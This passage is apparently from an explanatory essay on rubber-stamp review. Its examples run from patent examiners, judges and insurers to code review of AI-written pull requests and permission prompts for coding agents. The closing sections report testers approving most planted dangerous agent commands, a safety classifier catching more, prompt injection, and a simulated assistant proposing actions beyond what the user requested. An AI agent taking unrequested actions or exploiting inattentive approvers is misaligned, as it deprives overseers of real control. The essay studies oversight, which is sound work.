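| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
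| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points is large. Better applications are unlikely to explain the rise, because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners who cover the same technology. The share of applications from large companies also hardly changed from grade GS-11 upwards, and the share already filed abroad didn't change meaningfully at any grade.

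An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and then tended to drift down while the examiner stayed in the same grade. If examiners were simply becoming more lenient with age, or better at recognizing a good invention, the rate should have climbed gradually. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate over five percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Their pay kept rising during those years, so higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build a case for refusal more quickly, until the next promotion cuts the time they have to do so.

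Examiners also cut back on the most laborious part of the job. Obviousness made up about 45% of the grounds on which they rejected claims, and that share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners found about 55% of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share, a crude measure of how hard they searched, also fell by 5 points, or by 2 after accounting for experience.

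#### Were the extra patents bad ones?

A higher grant rate would be harmless if the examiners had been too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those the same examiner granted at GS-7.

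That difference looks small because it is an average over all the patents, most of which the examiner would have granted anyway. Suppose an examiner goes from granting 58 of every 100 applications to granting 68, and the share that both foreign offices accept falls from 48% to 41%. Each group then contains about 28 patents that succeeded abroad, so the ten extra patents added none. This calculation is rough. It assumes that the grant rate rose by as much for inventions with foreign applications as for the rest. The data are also compatible with a drop of only 3 points, in which case about three of the ten would have succeeded. With either drop, the extra patents look much weaker than the others.

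Looser supervision is the most serious rival explanation. A senior examiner has to approve a junior one's decisions, and the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all of their work alone. They might grant more patents because less of their work is checked. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Less supervision also wouldn't explain why examiners cut back mainly on rejections for obviousness, the most time-consuming ground, or why they became stricter again after a few years in a grade. Supervisors may still have informally checked less closely after each promotion, which could explain some of the effect.

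Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as one at GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That alone doesn't show that the Patent Office should give them the time, because with the same budget, longer reviews would mean fewer decisions and a longer backlog, which also harms inventors. Courts can also strike down bad patents later, though lawsuits are expensive and cover only a small fraction of patents. But Frakes and Wasserman conclude from a rough calculation that the savings on lawsuits would more than pay for the extra hours.

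By these estimates, GS-14 examiners still turned down roughly a quarter of applications. They missed more of the bad ones as they had less time, but their decisions depended on what they read.

### Appeals judges with more cases

A US appeals court reviews trial judges' decisions and can reverse them or, in effect, approve them by leaving them in place. Some appeals judges have long suspected that they leave more decisions in place when they are busy. Richard Posner thought that heavy caseloads had made appeals courts defer more to trial judges. John Gibbons pointed to a long decline in reversals while caseloads grew, but reversals may also have declined because people began to file weaker appeals.

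Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a better test. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Attorney General sped up deportation proceedings, and tens of thousands of immigrants appealed. Most of the appeals went to two regional appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads grew by more than 40%. In the Second Circuit, the annual number of appeals against federal agencies rose by roughly 2,400 between 2001 and 2005, an increase equal to nearly half of all the cases the court used to receive in a year.

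Huang studied civil appeals, which cover disputes such as copyright, injuries and civil rights. He left out the immigration appeals because a flood of hastily processed cases could easily differ in quality from earlier ones. The two flooded courts began to reverse trial judges less often in the unrelated civil cases. Part of the decline came from the courts dismissing more appeals before a panel of judges considered their merits, but reversals also fell among the appeals that reached a panel.

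Workload is a convincing explanation for several reasons. The courts had no say in the deportation policy, and the other regional courts, which received few of the extra cases, offer a comparison. Immigration appeals go directly from the agency to the appeals courts, so the surge couldn't have changed the civil cases by overloading the trial judges first. Huang left out criminal and prisoner appeals because a single change in federal law can alter the outcome of many of them at once.

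A few years earlier, 5 of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant. Each remaining judge had more work, and reversals fell then too. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to the years after 2001 caused the later decline. But this evidence comes from one of the same two courts, so it can't rule out that the Second Circuit responds to pressure in its own way.

The study is better evidence that workload changes decisions than that it makes them worse. Huang had no outside comparison, like the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices, to show which decisions were wrong. The judges might have been reversing too many rulings before the surge, but it would be a strange coincidence if extra immigration cases had corrected that. It seems more likely that some people lost appeals they would have won in a quieter year.

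The official standards of review stayed the same, so nobody reading a single opinion would have noticed the change. Huang warns that courts can diverge in this way without any judge announcing a disagreement, making a person's chance of winning depend on how many others are appealing in the same region.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police in the United States generally need a warrant from a judge to search a home. An officer sends the judge a sworn statement of the evidence, and the judge decides whether it amounts to probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The resident normally doesn't know about the application, so nobody argues against it.

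De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analyzed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020 (*Unwarranted Warrants*, 2025). Utah's system records, to the second, when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. Judges approved 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that judges approved more than 3,000 warrants in under a minute (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, 2026).

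The true reading times may be shorter, because the recorded time includes interruptions, such as when a judge opens an application and then answers the phone. An average adult reads about 238 words of nonfiction a minute, or roughly 700 words in three minutes. Judges probably read legal documents faster. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the length of the approved applications with the time spent on them, and conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half. The result held when they allowed for the explanations judges offered in interviews, such as repeated text, resubmitted applications and simple drunk-driving cases.

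#### Could the applications simply be good?

Judges could review applications carefully and still approve 98% of them. Officers have little to gain from an application that a judge will refuse, so they may not submit weak ones. In some districts, a prosecutor usually checks the application first. The standard of proof is also fairly low. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, judges on average equated probable cause with about 45% certainty, though answers ranged from 10% to 90%.

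A short review can be adequate, because much of each application comes from a template and a judge who has seen hundreds knows where to find the evidence. She can skip the paragraph about the officer's training without missing anything important.

But the quality of the applications can't easily explain the differences between judges. Within the same district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to approve a warrant, and some took seven times as long. Judges take turns on call, in shifts of a week to a month, so over three years they should see broadly similar applications. Differences that large suggest that the outcome depended partly on who was on call, and make it unlikely that every judge approved everything unread.

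De Figueiredo and colleagues also read a random selection of approved applications. Some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence, and others contained important errors that the judge had missed. The researchers couldn't calculate what share of faulty applications judges caught, because they would have needed the refused applications as well, and the state doesn't keep those for long. They would also have needed agreement on how many applications deserved approval, which is hard to get when judges disagree so widely about probable cause.

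Later court proceedings reveal few of the mistakes. A study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania found that defendants challenged physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Judges also seldom find out whether a search they approved turned up anything. A judge could therefore approve bad warrants for years without knowing it.

The Utah judiciary disputes the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). De Figueiredo and colleagues blame the way the process works and the pressures on it, rather than bad judges, and suspect that other states do no better. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, agrees that other states probably have similar problems.

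#### Did volume cause the quick reviews?

Most of Utah's judges also handle arrest warrants, protective orders, bail and first court appearances during the same shift. The state has about five trial judges for every 100,000 people, half the national average. This makes overload plausible, but unlike the other two studies, this one wasn't a natural experiment. Without a sudden change in workload, it can't separate the effect of workload from that of habit or trust in the police.

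Quick approvals don't require an electronic queue. In 1985, long before most police could apply for warrants electronically, Van Duizend and colleagues reported on 84 warrant proceedings they had watched in person. The median length was 2 minutes and 12 seconds, slightly shorter than in Utah. The comparison is loose, since the places and cases differed and an officer in the room can answer questions.

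Electronic applications may also have done harm by encouraging police to apply with weaker evidence. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the trouble of applying in person used to discourage police from seeking a warrant unless they were confident of their evidence. Now an officer can apply from anywhere with a phone signal. If that has let in more weak applications, a three-minute review lets through more bad warrants today than it did in the 1980s, even if judges are just as careful. The argument is plausible, but the Utah data can't test it because they begin nine years after the state introduced its system.

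Utah also wanted warrants to be quick. It built the system after its supreme court upheld a blood test done without a warrant, reasoning that the alcohol would have left the driver's blood before police could get a warrant. When an electronic warrant takes only minutes, a judge at least has to approve the test before police draw blood. A slower process might lead police to search without asking, which would be worse than a hurried review.

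### When nobody expected a careful reading

Overload explains less in the remaining cases, because the organization's own approval process discouraged reading or made it unnecessary. A useful test is to imagine halving the reviewers' workload. An overworked patent examiner would then search longer, while someone whose job is to sign a batch would probably just finish earlier.

#### Polish job centers

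In 2014, Poland's job centers began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the computer calculated a profile, which the clerk could change. Clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system.

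Panoptykon attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the first reason concerns volume. Clerks also had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it. They had formal authority over the profile, but the computer's calculation nearly always stood.

The clerks might have agreed with most of the profiles. A clerk who wanted a different result could also have influenced it beforehand by how she asked the questions or recorded the answers, and the case would still have counted as an acceptance. To find out whether clerks caught mistakes, someone would have had to compare the profiles with an independent assessment of the same people. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

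#### Cigna's batches of denials

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses the company would cover. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could approve the system's result by signing a denial of payment.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported from internal documents that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

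Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and that patients had received the care before the system checked the claim. Those points are relevant to how much harm the denials did, but they don't show that a doctor exercised any judgment, which nobody could do in 1.2 seconds.

Many of the denials may still have been correct under Cigna's rules. If a test isn't covered for a given diagnosis, reading the file might change nothing. But a doctor's review would be useful when the test and diagnosis don't match because of a wrong code, or because an unusual patient needed the test for a reason that only the file explains. A low number of appeals wouldn't show that such claims were rare, since many people don't contest a small medical bill.

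Hiring more doctors would not have fixed this, because the procedure gave them no reason to open a file. Patients sued, arguing among other things that Cigna had promised that a doctor would judge their claims but had used a computer to do it. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of one such lawsuit and allowed other parts to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had wrongly denied the patients' claims.

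#### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home has to go to court and provide an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain amount. The person who signs it swears to have personal knowledge of the facts. Employees at several large lenders had been signing these affidavits in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing after it came to light in 2010. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which leaves less than a minute for each in a 160-hour working month.

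Volume mattered more here than at Cigna. Foreclosures had soared after house prices collapsed, and the lenders needed far more affidavits. They could still have hired more people to check the files, or let the cases wait. Instead, they cleared the bottleneck by having a few employees sign whatever arrived without checking it.

US banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 companies for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found that most of the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the companies generally had the documents they needed to foreclose. A careful signer would have approved most of the same affidavits. But the regulators also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or had qualified for a trial reduction in payments, and a signer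 who didn't read the file could not have stopped them.

In 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering robo-signing and other abuses. Regulators had separately ordered lenders to hire independent consultants to review individual foreclosures and identify harmed borrowers. The review was so slow and expensive that in January 2013 the regulators ended it for ten companies, which agreed to provide $8.5 billion in payments and other help instead. Much of the money went to borrowers without anyone determining whether their foreclosures were wrongful.

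## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software teams keep a much fuller record of their reviews than the employees who signed foreclosure affidavits, who left almost no trace of what they had read. The teams' tools log every pull request, who reviewed it, how long it waited and what the reviewers wrote. These logs give a closer view of what happens when AI multiplies the work and the number of reviewers doesn't keep up.

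A pull request shows the lines its author wants to add, change or delete, usually with a description and the results of automated tests. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the reviewer works out what the change does, judges whether the tests cover the risks and asks about anything unclear. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, and the author revises the code until the reviewer approves it or someone closes the request. Besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the code so that more than one person can look after it, as Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) point out in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

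### One company's doubled load

He and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers opened between January 2024 and April 2026, at the company whose technology chief wanted output to double. Over that period, the share of requests the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. By the end, developers were opening 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

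At least one person reviewed 89% of requests at first and 68% by the end. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table applies the human figures to the engineer from the first section, who used to find five requests waiting in the morning and now finds ten.

| What happens to a request | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Of 5 requests before | Of 10 requests now |
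|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it and writes a comment | 39% | 21% | 2 | 2 |
| A person approves it without a comment | 50% | 47% | 2 or 3 | about 5 |
| No person reviews it | 11% | 32% | 0 or 1 | about 3 |

She still comments on two requests. The extra five get a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer at the company, who handles far fewer requests, shows the same pattern, with about three commented reviews a month throughout and roughly twice as many silent approvals by the end. Reviewers therefore commented about as much as before, but on a smaller share of the work.

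About half of all requests already got a silent approval before AI wrote much of the code, and some of those were presumably small changes that needed no comment. The larger change, shown in the last row of the table, is that nearly a third of requests now have no human reviewer. At least half of those must have had an AI review, since only 16% of all requests lacked one.

Waiting times also suggest that human review had become a bottleneck. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from the first commit (a saved change to the code) to the merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all requests, the slowest tenth got faster again in 2026 because more requests skipped commented review. Late in the study, the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval,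 so part of the fall in human review was due to company policy rather than reviewers who had stopped reading.

### Did more faults get through?

Reverts and later fixes stayed flat at the company, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written request of their own than within a week of merging another of their requests. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were busier, not that the code was worse. AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than other requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

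This is decent evidence that the AI-written requests were not much worse than the others. It is weaker evidence about the effect of losing human review, because it compares requests from the same month. If reviewers had less time for everything, they would review both kinds of request less thoroughly, and comparing the two would show little difference. AI-written requests could get 9% more comments than the others even if both kinds had become less likely to get any.

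Comment counts are also confusing here. By one of He and colleagues' estimates, average comments per request rose after June 2025, even though the share of requests with a commented review fell. Reviewers may have concentrated on fewer requests and discussed those at length. People also increasingly use comments to instruct AI agents, which adds to the count without anyone evaluating the code.

The measure of follow-up fixes is too noisy to detect a moderate rise in faults. Authors at this company opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of merged requests, mostly as part of their ordinary work. After adjusting for how busy the authors were, AI-written and other requests differed by 0.3 percentage points. A rough calculation from the reported p-value puts the margin of error at about 2 points either way. If 2 in every 100 AI-written requests contained a serious fault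 and the others contained none, the measure could miss the difference. It also leaves out fixes by a colleague, fixes in another repository and faults that took longer than two weeks to surface.

The revert rate is not very sensitive to a decline in review either. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are faulty, and reviewers used to catch 10 of them but now catch 5. The number of faults that get through rises by half, from 10 to 15. If one in five of those leads to a revert, reverts rise from 2 to 3. Engineers also revert changes for other reasons, such as a change of plan. With 10 of those reverts per 1,000 requests, the total rises from 12 to 13, and a slight improvement elsewhere would hide the difference. Engineers may also patch an old fault rather than revert the change that contained it, because later code depends on that change.

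He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 1.8 times as many requests as they otherwise would have, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. That would raise bug fixes from about 14% of all requests to about 20%. Part of the increase may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make a fix easier to recognize, but He and colleagues found that titles don't explain all of it. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether engineers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code.

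Quality may really have held steady. By the end, AI review tools covered most requests and may have caught what people used to catch. The requests that skipped human review may also have been the ones that least needed it.

### How to tell whether the lost review mattered

The most direct test is to have a second reviewer carefully check a random sample of requests that had just received a silent approval or no human review. If she found no serious fault in 500 requests, the true rate of serious faults would probably be below 0.6%. If she found ten, the company would know that about 2% of this work was seriously faulty, and it could see which kinds of fault were getting past the AI tools.

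A company could measure how much human review helps by randomly choosing some of its automatically approved changes to also get a full human review, then comparing how many failures each group causes. The choice should be random because teams presumably send their riskiest changes to a person. Those changes could cause more failures than the unreviewed ones even if the review helped a lot, so comparing them without randomizing could make human review look useless or harmful.

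Failure records would also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues that organizations examine the defects they discover, including how severe each one was, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review it had received. This process is slow because a serious defect may stay hidden for months. The study by He and colleagues could cover only the ten months after the company set its target, and much less time after AI began writing most of the code.

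Counting defects would still miss one purpose of review, which is to make sure someone understands the code. If nobody has read a piece of code, the team may find out only when it breaks and nobody can explain it. Finding such gaps earlier requires asking people to explain their work, as in the proposed comprehension audits.

### The same reviewers over time

Human review can decline at a company because its policy changes or because different people do the reviewing. Yu and colleagues instead followed individual reviewers. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by AI coding agents on GitHub, and included only projects with at least 100 stars. The 400 repeat reviewers they followed submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

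Yu and colleagues sorted these reviews into ten groups by how many agent-written requests the reviewer had already handled. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced, while demands for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The other reviews only commented, and a reviewer can comment several times before deciding, so these percentages don't measure how many requests reviewers accepted. Among reviews that either approved or demanded changes, approvals rose from about 71% to 88%.

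Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and 20% stayed the same. Over the ten groups, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, the 22% drop mentioned earlier. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Reviewers became more lenient toward agent-written requests but not toward human-written ones. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of agent-written requests and 37.8% of reviews of human-written ones in the same projects. By June, the share was about 10 points higher for agent-written requests, partly because it had fallen for human-written ones.

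Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience to trust the agents. A growing backlog may have made them slower to respond and more willing to approve in the end. Or they may have fallen into a habit of approving without looking closely. Yu and colleagues favor habit, probably made worse by workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments the most. They argue that someone who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

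That argument isn't very convincing. A reviewer with good evidence that an agent rarely makes mistakes has a sound reason to spend less time on its work, and better code gives even a careful reader less to comment on. The two trends may also be mechanically linked, because the dataset counts each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. A reviewer who replaces some comment-only reviews with approvals will approve more and probably comment less, however closely she reads.

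A backlog would explain the longer waits, but it should also have made reviewers more likely to approve human-written requests, and they became less likely to. People may have given the agents more of the easy tasks and kept the hard ones. Approvals would then rise for agents and fall for people without any change in how carefully reviewers read. The agents' requests didn't get shorter over the period, but length is a poor guide to difficulty.

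Among reviewers who had worked with several agents, approvals rose by about 9 points for each of three agents. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed and not the code. But approvals would also rise together if all three agents had improved, and all four of the main agents in the dataset received updates during 2025. A measure of code quality, which the study lacks, would do much to show which explanation is right.

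Yu and colleagues also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This would be evidence against the explanation that the agents improved, since better code should get more approvals from new reviewers too. But experience and date increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Open-source projects

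*Comprehension Audits* covers a longer period and many more requests. It examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organizations with public AI projects. In requests without traceable AI use, comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 rate, the drop mentioned earlier. In requests with traceable AI use, the rate fell to 36%.

As at the company, the number of comments seems not to have fallen, but the amount of code grew faster. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. At 46% of the old comment rate, that much code would draw about 30% more comments than before, and at 36%, about the same number. AI tools may also use more lines for the same job, which would lower the rate even if reviewers questioned decisions as often as they used to.

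Review coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that use automation to submit requests in bulk, each of which had at least 300 requests merged in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% at the low point of the later period. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so newer projects account for part of the decline.

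*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev data. Another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, which leaves 16% with any visible human involvement. But an unreviewed request was not necessarily merged. Maintainers may have closed it after a glance or left it open. The study also had to count requests without comments as unreviewed, so the 61% includes any that someone approved without commenting.

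The figure probably also has more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat agents' work. In projects that had both kinds of request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Measures of scrutiny based on comments should therefore exclude such instructions.

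Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, extended the same dataset and counted merged requests separately, so that abandoned requests wouldn't skew the results. When a person submitted work done with an AI agent, 79% of the merged requests had no review or comment from anyone except the author and bots. The figure was 19.8% for people's requests with no identified AI involvement. Yet when the request came from an AI agent's own account, fewer than 2% merged without a response from a person.

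The contrast may depend largely on whose account opened the request. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and comments on it. She counts as an outside reviewer if the agent's account opened the request, but not if she opened it herself, because then she is the author. The 79% is therefore the share of requests with no visible second reader, and the share that nobody read could be much lower. Gao and colleagues also didn't compare the difficulty of the tasks, and they suspect that people mostly used AI for easy ones. Even so, a missing second reader matters if the author hasn't understood the code either.

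### Whether AI review tools ease the load

AI can also help people review code. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better, and 68% said it had made them faster.

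But developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of requests than those who didn't. This probably doesn't mean that the tools add to the load, since people with too much to review have the most reason to try them. Developers who review faster may also receive more requests. Overall, 56% said keeping up had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

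About 47% also said that their reviews now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One developer said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

The drop in comments may have a more favorable explanation. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as whether the design makes sense and whether the change solves the right problem. If AI tools now catch the small mistakes, a reviewer can leave fewer comments and still do the more valuable part of the job.

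Understanding a change is harder when its author can't explain it. About half of the developers said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, compared with 26% who said less often. An author who understands the code can tell a reviewer in two minutes what it is for and what it might break. If the author doesn't know, the reviewer has to work it out alone, which adds to the set-up time that a hurried reviewer is already short of.

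Reviewers can refuse to take on that work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a request. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and someone who would answer for the code after it merged. Without these, they said they would be more likely to postpone the request, pass it to someone else or reject it. Some of these answers were about imagined scenarios, and an engineer whose company has told everyone to merge twice as much may feel less free to refuse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reviewers may have turned more of them down, or authors may have abandoned more experiments because AI had made them easier to try.

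## Permission prompts for AI agents

A pull request shows the code an AI agent has written, but it may not show other actions the agent took, such as installing a package, reading a file of passwords or deleting a folder. Coding agents therefore ask the user for permission before some actions. These permission prompts come far more often than pull requests do.

### What the user sees

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to fix a failing test. The agent reads files, edits code and runs programs to do this. In manual mode, it displays a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and waits for approval before running it. The developer can allow the command once, allow it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. A long task can involve hundreds of steps. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues,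 2026) complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

Developers can't always judge a command by reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project defines what gets deleted. In one project the command deletes only temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history, and the prompt looks the same in both. To review the command properly, the developer would have to open that file, which takes much longer than reading a line of text.

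### Refusing commands and refusing plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate more than halved in five months. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

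Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting on it, and users reject 39% of these plans. The same people who click through commands are evidently willing to refuse some things, which suggests that it matters whether they are reviewing a whole plan or a single command. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they are still thinking about what they want. By the time they are asked to approve a command, they have moved on to something else, and the command may mean little without the steps around it.

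The plan figure doesn't prove this, though, because plans may be wrong more often than commands. An agent can misunderstand a vague request in many ways, whereas most commands are routine. Users also reject plans as a normal way of asking for changes, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a serious mistake.

The two percentages also cover very different amounts of work. If users refused each command independently 3% of the time, they would refuse at least one command in about 39% of tasks with 16 prompts. Per task, they might therefore object to commands as often as to plans. A fairer test would put the same fault in a plan for some users and in a command for others, then compare how many notice it. Some faults could appear only in the commands, since a plan to tidy old files doesn't list every file the agent will delete.

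### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval rate of 97% could be right if nearly all commands are safe. To find out whether people would stop a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

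The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The table combines the two results.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
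| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and a tester had checked each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Research on habituation would predict this decline. But if testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874, so the decline during the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the command, or not cared what it did.

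Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, perhaps because people who approve everything get through more prompts.

### How far the result applies

The testers had little reason to protect the files because the environment was disposable. On their own computers, they could have lost weeks of work. Some testers might therefore have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway. The catch rate among developers working on their own projects is probably higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier on these commands.

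Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which is realistic because such commands are rare. With over a thousand testers, the average catch rate is fairly precise (roughly 12% to 16%), but one trial per person can't show whether a few careful testers would catch nearly everything or everyone would catch a little. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused about 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users do with all commands, a catch rate of 17% means some testers were reading, while a rate of 5% is close to what random refusals would produce.

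Anthropic published the results in the announcement that its classifier would replace manual approval by default, so it also had an interest in choosing a test the classifier would do well on. Commands that are clearly dangerous from their text suit a classifier that reads text, but they are less useful for showing how much better than any classifier a user knows what they meant by a request.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's post, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) finds the main conclusion easy to believe. He accepts that people asked to confirm every few steps won't do it safely, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He would rather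 run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. The closest experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was traveling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked an average of 59.6% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of the necessary ones.

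| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,053 | 34 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description of the action |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Actions that should be refused | 1 | 7 |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

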